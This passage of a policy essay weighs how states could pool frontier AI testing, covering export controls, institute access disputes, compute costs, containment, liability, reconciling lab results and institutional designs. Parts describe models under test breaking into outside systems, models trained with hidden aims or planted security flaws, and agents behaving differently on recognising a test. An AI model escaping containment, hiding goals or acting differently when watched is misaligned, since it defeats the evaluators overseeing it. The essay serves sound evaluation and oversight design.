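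The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days before the end of June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which explicitly covers deemed exports and re-exports. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. The company began restoring access on 1 July, under what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a "fragile truce".

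The restriction lasted 18 days. A centre halfway through testing Fable 5 would have had to stop without warning, because the order took effect the day it arrived.

### The dispute over British access

AISI helped to test Fable 5 before its launch but did not receive a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September 2026. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. De Zoete added that AISI still received other models early and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

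On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said that the government wanted time to secure American systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early access to Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra seems hard to reconcile with this policy, unless American agencies had already finished testing both models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had twice within a month declined to submit a model to AISI.

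American officials would understandably want to go first, so that they could repair any weaknesses the model might find in their government's systems before anyone abroad had it. Every other country whose systems the model could attack has the same reason to go first, but would have to wait.

The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, when The Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access. That was 17 days after Politico's report, but the restriction had started earlier. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Few countries could arrange a meeting like the recent summit with King Charles, which Narayan credited with helping ministers and technology executives to talk.

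Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not give a full list, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation.

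No published order appears to have barred OpenAI or Anthropic from sharing their models. Anthropic seems to have followed an informal request, which a centre could not have challenged in court.

### What this would mean for a multinational staff

The two American measures would have affected a pooled centre differently.

| | June directive | September request |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricted | Use of two models by any foreign national | Early sharing of new models with AISI |
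| Centre outside the US | Foreign staff would lose access at once | If it covered the centre too, everyone would wait for American tests to finish |
| Centre inside the US | Foreign staff would still lose access | The centre might get models sooner, if Washington trusted it |
| Best protection | A standing licence that covers the staff | A promise of access by a fixed date |

If 20 of a centre's 100 evaluators were American, the June directive would have barred the other 80. The centre might have continued with only its American evaluators, but the other members would then have had to accept results that none of their own people could check. In practice, even the American evaluators would have lost access, because Anthropic switched off the models for all its customers.

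Before the centre opened, the members could ask the United States for an agreement that gave the centre a standing licence covering all its vetted staff, whatever their nationality, and promised access to each model a fixed number of days before release. The US government would probably insist on an exception for national security, as host countries do with visas. If it used the exception to suspend access, the agreement could at least require it to give its reasons in confidence and review the suspension every week. The members would also need to be careful about whom they admitted, because the US government is unlikely to license nationals of a rival state.

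A centre that lost access could still test open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights publicly. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Evaluators could study these open models in full depth without anyone's permission. But closed models with similar abilities would already have been available for months, so the results would come too late to influence their release.

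### Computing power

In AISI's Zero Energy tests, a demanding evaluation, the median run cost \$168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and \$429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the test. If six specialists worked on it full time at the €200,000 a year each assumed earlier, their work cost €500,000, enough to pay for more than a thousand runs at the higher price. Pooling therefore saves most on tests like Zero Energy, which cost far more to develop than to run once.

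The total still adds up. Suppose a centre has 50 tests this expensive, runs each ten times and tests 20 models a year. At \$429 a run, it would spend

$$50 \times 10 \times 20 \times \$429 \approx \$4.3 \text{ million}.$$

That is modest compared with a staff bill of €20 million. If the centre used ten times as much computing power for each run, to look for abilities that a cheaper test would miss, it would spend \$43 million on computing, about twice its staff bill. Most tests are simpler than Zero Energy, so a similar programme could cost much less.

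Time can be a tighter limit than money. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours. Ten such runs one after another would take nearly 18 days, too long if the developer allows two weeks. The centre could finish all ten in two or three days if it had ten copies of the simulated network and the developer let it run ten copies of the model at once.

When a centre tests a model through an interface, the developer supplies the computing power for the model and sets the price, and the centre only needs machines for the test environment. If the centre receives the weights, it has to run the model itself. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Holding it would take at least 11 processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each, plus more for the model's working memory. Two servers with eight processors each might be enough for one copy and could cost around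 a million dollars. These figures are illustrative, since developers rarely publish the size of their models.

The centre may find it harder to obtain the right processors than to pay for them. Google runs its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, and moving a model to different hardware takes engineering work that only the developer can do well. Members could lend the centre time on their national supercomputers, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, but many researchers share those machines, which may not be secure enough for unreleased model weights. The centre could reasonably own enough machines for its most sensitive tests and use developers' or rented computing for the rest.

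### Keeping a model inside the test

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. On 13 October about 400 scientists, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body. They want organisations that develop or test models with advanced hacking skills, which would include a shared testing centre, to adopt strict containment standards immediately. They also want frontier models to be air-gapped (physically cut off from outside networks) at first and placed under independent oversight.

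The scientists blame poor security as well as the models. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The two sides disagree about how dangerous AI may become, but a testing centre would have to improve its engineering either way.

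A full air gap is difficult to keep when testing a model through an interface, because the test needs a connection to the developer. In a typical hacking test, the model stays on the developer's servers and sends written commands to the centre's software, which runs them in the simulated network and sends back the results. The centre can limit the connection to a gateway that passes only this text, keep local copies of any software the model may need, and have someone on duty who can cut the link.

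A complete air gap requires the model and the simulated network to be in the same sealed room, either at the centre or on the developer's premises, so stricter containment requires the kinds of access that developers are most reluctant to give. A gateway is probably enough for a test of chemistry questions, where the model has no tools and can only write answers. The centre should insist on the sealed room when it tests a model that can attack computer networks.

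AISI had help with Zero Energy from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, but a misconfigured router still gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, which made the test easier. A similar mistake in the barrier around a test could let a model out, so a separate team should try to break through the barrier before each new kind of test. The US institute has also published advice on this, which NIST lists as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*.

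### Who pays for harm outside the test

If a model escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers in a country that is not a member of the centre, the developer could blame the centre's barrier, and the centre could blame the developer for understating what the model could do. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the task force, has pointed to existing product-liability law as one way to hold developers accountable. But that law mainly covers products already on the market, and courts may not apply it to an unreleased model in someone else's laboratory.

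If the centre had the usual immunity of an international organisation, the hospital would have trouble suing it. Haitians faced this problem after UN peacekeepers brought cholera to their country in 2010. The UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity from their lawsuit. The UN later apologised and set up a fund, but governments gave only a small part of the \$400 million the UN sought. A testing centre that treated victims this way would lose public support quickly, and its host would probably suffer too.

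The 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects offers a better rule. A state that launches a satellite must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. If an international organisation is responsible for the launch, the injured state claims from it first. If the organisation has not paid what it owes within six months, the injured state can claim the full amount from any member that has joined the convention.

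The members of an AI centre could accept the same duty towards outsiders and decide afterwards whether they or the developer were at fault. The contract for each test could make the developer repay the centre if the developer had concealed a known ability of the model, and leave the cost with the centre if the barrier had failed. Insurers may refuse to cover such a new risk or charge heavily for it, so the centre should have a separate reserve for claims. Otherwise one accident could use up the money meant to keep the centre running when a member leaves.

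## How several laboratories reach one accepted result

Two competent laboratories can test the same model and get different scores. If the higher score would delay a valuable product, the developer and its home state will cite the lower one. A pooled centre with more than one laboratory therefore needs a way to find out why scores differ and to settle on a result. The same problem arises if members repeat the centre's tests at home. The International Network's three joint tests give some idea of how large the differences can be.

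### The pilot of 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so they did not have to negotiate access. As the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported, all three tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The teams used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and their experts met weekly.

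| Institute | Maths (% correct) | Reading (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. When the teams read each other's code and transcripts, they found that their software picked out the final answer differently and set different limits on answer length. After they corrected this, the three scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

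The 9.4-point gap in the reading test came instead from the instructions each team gave the model. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions, while the Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving their instructions. Neither approach was wrong, because the British score indicates what a casual user might get from the model and the American score what a more careful user might get. The members of a pooled centre would have to decide before the test which of these they wanted to measure.

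### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

Nine members ran the next exercise, in the months up to February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise. Some were about crime, privacy or intellectual property, and others were designed to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the main tests. Another AI model then graded the answers, as did people who knew the languages.

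The human graders accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. But the score depended heavily on the grader. The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on about 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human graders rejected 81, of which the AI judge had accepted 40. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information.

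The human grades had problems too. Some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and the Japanese graders could see the AI judge's verdict before they gave their own. The Canadian team noticed that one prompt meant to test respect for copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Because copyright law differs between countries, two laboratories could follow the same grading instructions correctly and still disagree.

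### Agents that use tools

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In the part that Singapore led, two agents with simulated tools were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others might lead an agent to leak private information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. Two AI judges disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

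A weak agent can also look safe. The Canadian institute found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but could not finish it because they struggled with the translated tools. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

The UK led the cybersecurity tests, which it ran with Australia and the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission reports its office's role in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The three members gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark made by far the biggest difference. Removing a single tool or rewording the instructions had no clear effect, and doubling the amount of text an agent could use helped agents solve almost no extra puzzles. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more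 random, lowered one model's success rate. This was Model E according to the detailed results, but Model F according to the list of key findings.

In the pilot, step-by-step reasoning had been associated with a much higher reading score, but instructions encouraging such reasoning did not help the agents tested on hacking. The settings that matter vary with the model and the test, so a centre cannot rely on a fixed list of them.

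Faults in the tests caused some failures. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of the ten attempts at it to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. Separate teams can each build their own version of a test to find such faults, as the Singaporean and South Korean institutes did for another agent exercise in 2026.

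The US institute did not take part in either of the later exercises, although the hacking tests used some of its software. The results are therefore a weaker precedent for a body that would mostly test American models.

### The best-practice document

In July 2026 the Network (also known as NAAIMES) published advice based on its members' work. *Best Practice* (2026) distinguishes between how a laboratory gets answers from a model and how it grades them. The grading should stay the same whenever scores are compared. Prompts and settings can differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do, since an instruction that suits one model may confuse another. Evaluators should record every change and the reason for it, and check an automated grader against human judgements on a sample of answers.

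This would have prevented some of the confusion in the pilot. But the document covers only existing automated tests, mostly of ability. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and the interpretation of results. A pooled centre would need common rules for all of these. AISI says the members plan to work on agents next.

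### When a gap is only chance

Even laboratories with identical methods will get different scores if they use different tasks. Suppose two laboratories each draw 100 tasks at random from the same large pool. The model solves 60 per cent of them in one laboratory and 70 per cent in the other. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much such a gap varies by luck, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.067,$$

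or 6.7 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, a gap has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This gap is only 1.5 times as large, and luck alone would produce one at least this big about one time in seven.

If each laboratory runs 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores falls to 2.1 points. A gap of 10 points is almost five times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The laboratories still do not know the cause, which could be a different model version, a software error or better instructions.

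The two laboratories need fewer tasks if both use the same ones and compare the results task by task. Suppose that, of 100 shared tasks, the model solves 12 only in the second laboratory and two only in the first. The gap is again 10 points, but its standard error is about 3.6 points, because luck in the choice of tasks no longer matters. The laboratories can also start by reading the transcripts for the 14 tasks on which their results differ.

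*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, sets out the national institute's advice on reporting such uncertainty. It gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of scores that similar questions would be expected to produce) of 74 to 89 per cent. It warns against ranking models whose intervals overlap, but overlap is only a rough guide. If two models scored 60 and 70 per cent on 200 tasks each, their intervals would overlap slightly, yet the gap between the scores would be just over twice its standard error, which is usually counted as statistically significant.

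Repeating the same tasks reduces uncertainty less than adding new ones does. In the hacking exercise, the uncertainty stopped falling after about five attempts at each task.

### How the OPCW checks its laboratories

The OPCW tests a sample for chemical weapons by sending it to national laboratories that it has designated. To be designated, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and good grades in the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse the same prepared samples.

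One laboratory prepares the samples, for instance by adding chemicals to soil or water, and another helps evaluate the results. The laboratories taking the test do not know what the samples contain and have 15 days to report. They must identify the relevant chemicals and support each finding with data from more than one technique. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical weapon that is not in the sample, because the same mistake in a real case could lead to a false accusation against a state.

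To keep its designation, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and a B in its three most recent tests. If it falls below that, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and the laboratory then receives no real samples until it qualifies again.

The OPCW divides each sample and has at least two designated laboratories analyse it. It also sends them control samples whose contents it knows, without telling them which samples are controls. One of these controls caused a political dispute in April 2018, after Sergei Skripal was poisoned in the English city of Salisbury. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a different chemical agent from the one Britain had named. The OPCW replied that one of its control samples had contained a chemical used to make BZ. A centre that hides prepared models among real ones could face a similar leak,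 so it should keep a sealed record of the prepared models that it can open if someone misrepresents the results.

### A prepared sample for AI

The closest AI equivalent of a prepared sample is a model deliberately trained to misbehave. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which could use the model only through an interface, did not. The laboratories in a proficiency test would therefore need the same access, or their grades would partly reflect differences in access.

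A pooled centre could take an open-weight model and train it to put a security flaw in 20 per cent of the programs it writes for banks. Each laboratory would get this copy and an unaltered one, without knowing which was which. To pass, a laboratory would have to identify the altered copy, describe what triggers the flaws and estimate how often they occur. With 400 requests for bank software, the standard error of that estimate would be 2 percentage points, so the centre could accept any answer from 16 to 24 per cent. A laboratory that reported the planted behaviour in the unaltered copy would fail.

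The preparers would know less about this sample than chemists know about theirs. Training can change a model in ways nobody intended, and a good laboratory might find a real fault that is missing from the answer key, so the centre should let laboratories contest their grades. Planted behaviour may also be easier or harder to find than behaviour that emerges in ordinary training. A laboratory that does well with a small open model may still be unable to run a long hacking test on a frontier one.

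Unlike soil samples, models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the Network's third exercise, some agents noticed that their surroundings were simulated. In the English tests, this happened at least twice with one model and five times with the other. The centre could train a prepared model to behave well whenever it sees signs of a test, then check whether laboratories can hide those signs or detect the change in behaviour. This check would cover only the signs the preparers had thought of.

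Tests of AI models are also harder to repeat than chemical tests. The OPCW can keep part of a sample to analyse again, but a developer may update or withdraw a model. The contract for each test should oblige the developer to keep the tested version available for, say, a year. Even then, a second laboratory with better tools might get a higher score six months later, though neither laboratory made a mistake. Because testing tools can improve this quickly, a laboratory's certificate should cover only certain kinds of test and expire quickly.

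### Rules for a shared result

Certified laboratories will still disagree sometimes, so the centre needs to decide how to handle disagreements before anyone sees a score. Before testing, the laboratories should register the model version, the tasks, the grading method and the number of attempts. The Network's members discussed this idea after the pilot. The laboratories should run some tests with identical settings to expose errors. Each laboratory should then use its own methods to try to get the model's best performance.

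The protocol must also specify how to combine the scores. The average of the three reading scores in the pilot is 77.8. If the members want to know what the model can do, the American score of 82.7 is more useful, because the model reached it with good instructions. But the highest of several scores is often partly due to luck, so another laboratory should repeat the best method on new tasks before the centre adopts the result.

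The developer should be able to comment on the draft on the same terms as its home government, for instance to point out a wrong model version or a broken tool. But a developer that wants its model to look harmless has no reason to report a fault that lowers the model's hacking score, such as a misnamed file, so the laboratories have to look for those faults themselves.

**Dissent.** A laboratory that still disagrees should publish a short note stating which choice it disputes and what score it would have reported. The laboratory's scientists should write the note, since member governments can comment separately. A developer could exploit such notes to cast doubt on the whole report, but hiding the disagreement would probably do more damage if it later leaked.

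**Secrecy.** ISED distinguishes three audiences for sensitive findings: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need the details to fix a weakness. If evaluators cannot publish a set of dangerous questions, ISED advises them to explain how they created and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. They should also keep part of their ordinary test sets private. At least two laboratories should be able to see all the secret material, so that they can check each other's work.

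**A deadline.** If a developer gives the centre two weeks with a model before release, the laboratories might divide the time like this:

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm the model version and run a few identical tests |
| 2–8 | Run the main tests in parallel |
| 9–10 | Compare scores and read each other's transcripts |
| 11–12 | Receive the developer's comments and repeat disputed tests |
| 13 | Write any dissenting notes |
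| 14 | Release the result |

This schedule is much faster than the pilot, which took two months even though it used easy tests and a model that anyone could download. The laboratories would have to practise on older models first. If they could not agree by day 14, the centre should release their separate scores with an explanation. Without that rule, anyone who disliked the result could gain by prolonging the argument until the model was on sale.

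### What rival states could share

These rules require laboratories to show each other a lot of their work, which is much easier for allies than for rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of technical work by whether sharing them would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or create opportunities for sabotage.

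They concluded that rivals could more easily share protocols and research on ways to verify claims about an AI system than infrastructure and evaluations. They do not advise against cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. Some software for running evaluations, such as Inspect and Moonshot, probably reveals little sensitive information.

The main difficulty with joint evaluations is elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. A laboratory cannot repeat another's result without knowing how it was obtained, but elicitation methods can also make the model more useful to a rival's army or intelligence service. Joint tests may also give each side privileged access to the other's systems, which it could use to tamper with them.

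Members of a centre that includes rivals could agree on grading rules, report formats and ways to confirm a model's version. They could also take the same proficiency tests, using samples prepared from open models. A smaller group of allies would keep the most sensitive questions and methods to itself. The other members could check a laboratory's general competence, but would have to trust its findings on subjects such as biological weapons.

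The OPCW has designated American, Chinese and Russian laboratories. Its tests rely on analytical chemistry that all three countries already know well, so taking part reveals little about their weapons research.

A state that helps to write a verification tool could leave a hidden way to cheat in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would work for software that checks a model's version, but the centre could not publish its secret test questions.

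## Three ways to apply the environmental model to AI testing

States that want to share AI testing could give existing institutes a mandate to work for other countries, build one laboratory together, or set up a small office that sends AI models to several regional sites. Each design borrows something from the environmental centres, but only by analogy, because the published proposals for international AI testing bodies appear to be based on other precedents.

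The 2026 proposals cite a wide range of precedents. A July article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, compares a network of AI institutes to the internet. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, draws on the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators unrelated to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that states build testing platforms and benchmark datasets together, and cites the World Health Organization's rules for reporting epidemics. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that bodies such as the OPCW could pool experts, tools and emergency funding for AI-related weapons risks. Environmental centres may be missing from these proposals because they rarely handle secrets and few people outside environment ministries know about them.

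The designs below use the hypothetical ten-member group and €100 million budget from the funding example. Member A is the richest member and is home to a large AI developer.

| | Endorsed institutes | Central laboratory | Office with regional sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | A memorandum, then a vote to endorse each institute | A treaty | A treaty for the office, then a contract with each site |
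| Host | Each institute's own state | One state | One state for the office and three others for the sites |
| Money | Hosts pay for their institutes; a joint fund pays for extra work | Assessed contributions | Assessed contributions, with which the office buys testing |
| Staff | National employees | The laboratory's own employees and people on loan | The office's own employees; site staff stay with their institutes |
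| Access to models | Each institute's own agreements | The laboratory's agreements | The office's agreements, which cover named sites |
| Output | Separate reports in a common format | One report | One report, with any dissenting notes |

### Existing institutes with a wider mandate

The ten governments first sign a memorandum on what a regional centre must do for the countries it serves. A centre might have to spend a fifth of its testing time on their requests and send them the results as soon as its own government gets them. Any member can then nominate its institute, and the others vote on whether to endorse it, much as the Stockholm Convention's members do. Suppose four members, including A, each have an institute good enough to nominate. These institutes could start work as regional centres within a year, because nobody has to build or rent anything.

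The four hosts keep paying for their institutes. The ten members together add €5 million a year for a small secretariat, proficiency tests and travel, of which A pays €1.1 million. Every two years the members review each centre by testing it on models with planted faults, rather than by counting its workshops. A centre that fails loses its endorsement for that kind of test.

Access is the weak point. An institute's contract with a developer probably limits who may see the model and the full results, and a memorandum among governments cannot override that contract. Until developers agree to change these contracts, the other members may get little more than tests of models already on sale.

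The environmental centres were also built for training, which would transfer well to AI because it needs no secrecy. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) argues that in many regions governance works by building skills, since peer support achieves more than sanctions where governments have little capacity. This is plausible for officials who need to understand a test report or check a released chatbot in a local language. But training cannot make a developer hand over an unreleased model or secure a server room against theft. The members should therefore endorse institutes separately for training and for secret testing, and expect far fewer to qualify for secret testing.

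Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, propose an African AI safety institute that could become a regional centre of this kind. They also call for test sets covering at least 25 African languages and a yearly forum under the African Union. One reason they give is that international debates on AI safety have largely ignored African concerns such as election deepfakes and dependence on foreign technology companies. They also found that only 26.8 per cent of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. For most of the others, sharing one institute is probably more realistic than founding their own.

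Segun and colleagues wrote that no African country had a dedicated institute, although Kenya has belonged to the International Network since 2024. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, credit Kenya's institute with a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but found no public record that it has its own computing power for evaluations. (Adan and Wiaterek also worked on the African proposal, so the two papers are not fully independent.)

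Their study examined who did what in the Network's three joint tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the agent tests, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran them and scored the answers with its own tools. There is also no record of Canada, a much richer country, running models in any of the exercises. The authors acknowledge that the two countries may have preferred this division of work. Still, the division suggests that endorsing an institute would not by itself enable it to test a model without help.

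Dividing work by region also makes less sense for AI testing than for environmental work. Wind carries ammonia from one country's farms to its neighbour's forests, but a model released in California can be available in Nairobi and Oslo on the same day. Centres would do better to divide the work by expertise, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Regional centres are well placed to find faults that appear in particular languages or local uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken when people use less common languages or mix languages in one prompt. In the Network's agent tests, automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan and Wiaterek's study. A regional centre's results would matter everywhere, because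 an attacker in any country can translate a request into Kiswahili. Southeast Asia already has a network that could take on some of this work, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, mentioned in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much more powerful periodic review, in which an International AI Organization certifies how well each state oversees its developers. National regulators would deal with the companies, which should worry states with leading developers less than foreign inspectors would. The organisation could also monitor companies on behalf of states that lack the staff, so poor countries could take part cheaply.

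Certification would matter because members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to those states. Such international schemes often fail because each government hopes others will take on the burden of enforcement. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a state that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate.

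The threat of losing a market gives states a much better reason to pass a review than the threat of losing a title, but it also gives them a reason to pressure the reviewers. A Basel centre with a poor score loses some prestige, while a state that failed this review could lose billions in trade, so its diplomats would dispute the findings. Trager and colleagues hoped governments could agree on the structure within six months of a summit, but more than three years later no such organisation appears to exist.

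### One central laboratory

Under the second design, the ten members sign a treaty that creates a laboratory in one of them, preferably not A. It employs about 100 evaluators, some on loan, and owns enough machines for its most sensitive tests. The members pay the whole €100 million through assessed contributions. The laboratory negotiates with developers in its own name, and its director releases one report on each model.

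*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies develop advanced AI together, which would spread fixed costs as joint testing does. It argues that such a project could also recruit well, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left home long ago and may not want to return. Researchers who want to build models would also be harder to recruit to a testing laboratory than to a development project.

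Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the national institutes in five phases:

1. Run the first evaluations of frontier models.
2. Develop the network of institutes.
3. Agree on safeguards at AI summits.
4. Monitor whether states comply.
5. Try out audits and inspections of data centres.

Belfield's agency would be as much an inspectorate as a laboratory. States would join because only those with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips. The plan depends on AI progress continuing to require huge, visible data centres, and Belfield accepts that the case for it weakens if developers can train powerful models with less computing power or across scattered sites.

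Each phase of Belfield's sequence can be useful even if the next one never happens. Governments have carried out the first two phases, but the United States did not take part in the third joint test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that the US withdrawal has made the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal". That seems too harsh, since the Network later published its best-practice guide in July. But monitoring and inspections would need far more agreement than the guide did.

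Other proposals also start from nuclear inspections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests a body that would check compliance through features built into AI chips and run audits when states dispute the result. It also cites Robinson's 2025 proposal for a UN-convened agency, negotiated by the United States and China, that would start by 2028. Checking chips can reveal how much computing a company used for training, but someone still has to test what the finished model can do.

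A new laboratory might duplicate the work of national institutes. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says its 2026 grants are meant to address this problem, among others, as well as the danger that governments will dismantle the institutes. The Atlantic Council article favours better coordination over more organisations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked states both to build on existing mechanisms and to explore a new institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

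Besides wasting money, the laboratory could take staff from existing institutes. AISI has a little over 100 technical staff, so if the laboratory hired 30 of them with tax-free salaries, it would build its own capacity by weakening one of the world's best testers. For members without an institute, however, the laboratory would duplicate nothing. The laboratory could limit the harm by recruiting slowly and concentrating on long, expensive tests that no institute can run alone.

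### A small office and three regional sites

The third design separates the contracts from the testing, as EMEP separates its centres' technical work from its members' negotiations. An office of about 50 people, which costs €16 million a year, sets the protocols, negotiates with developers and compares the results. Three sites in different countries do the testing for €28 million each. They could be national institutes or university laboratories, but their staff work for the office only under contract.

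Suppose a developer in A has a new model. It notifies the office, which confirms the version and assigns the model to two sites outside A. Both sites follow the two-week schedule described earlier. The office then compares their scores and releases one report. The third site, which may be in A, stays in reserve in case the first two disagree.

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes something close to this. It argues that the existing system has too few kinds of evaluators, allocates their effort poorly and makes it hard for them to share knowledge. The proposed consortium would decide which evaluations matter most, accredit evaluators and delegate the work to them.

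They also point out that communication becomes complicated when every developer, evaluator and regulator deals separately with all the others. Ten members negotiating separately with six developers would need 60 agreements, whereas the office would need six with developers and three contracts with sites. Developers would save time too, which gives them some reason to cooperate.

Having the office assign the sites also prevents what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a race to the bottom, in which evaluators may become lenient to win work. However, their consortium would include developers as well as evaluators, and an organisation that has to report its own members' dangerous products has a conflict of interest. Excluding developers entirely would be foolish, because they know their models best and control access to them, but the office could consult them about methods without giving them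 a vote.

The sites would also help give poorer countries a reason to join. Stauffacher favours binding rules only for extreme risks from models above a high threshold of training computation and capability, and voluntary cooperation on evaluation methods. He argues that most states will accept such rules only if they also get access to the technology, for instance through shared regional computing centres. A site in Africa, partly funded by A and B, would offer that exchange on a small scale.

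Such a site could still end up only running other people's tests. To prevent this, Adan and Wiaterek's team suggest that every participant should lead work on at least one kind of harm, including the scoring, and have its own access to models and computing power under written terms lasting several years. They also suggest that each participant should be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools it helped to build.

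These conditions are sensible for testing whether a model helps with scams in Kiswahili. They are harder to apply to testing whether it helps with biological weapons, because a site publishing on its own could reveal dangerous details, and a site that left the system might take secret test questions with it. The contracts could let sites publish the results of ordinary tests freely but require two other sites to check the results of sensitive tests before publication.

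More sites also mean more places where a model could leak. If each has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak at $N$ sites is

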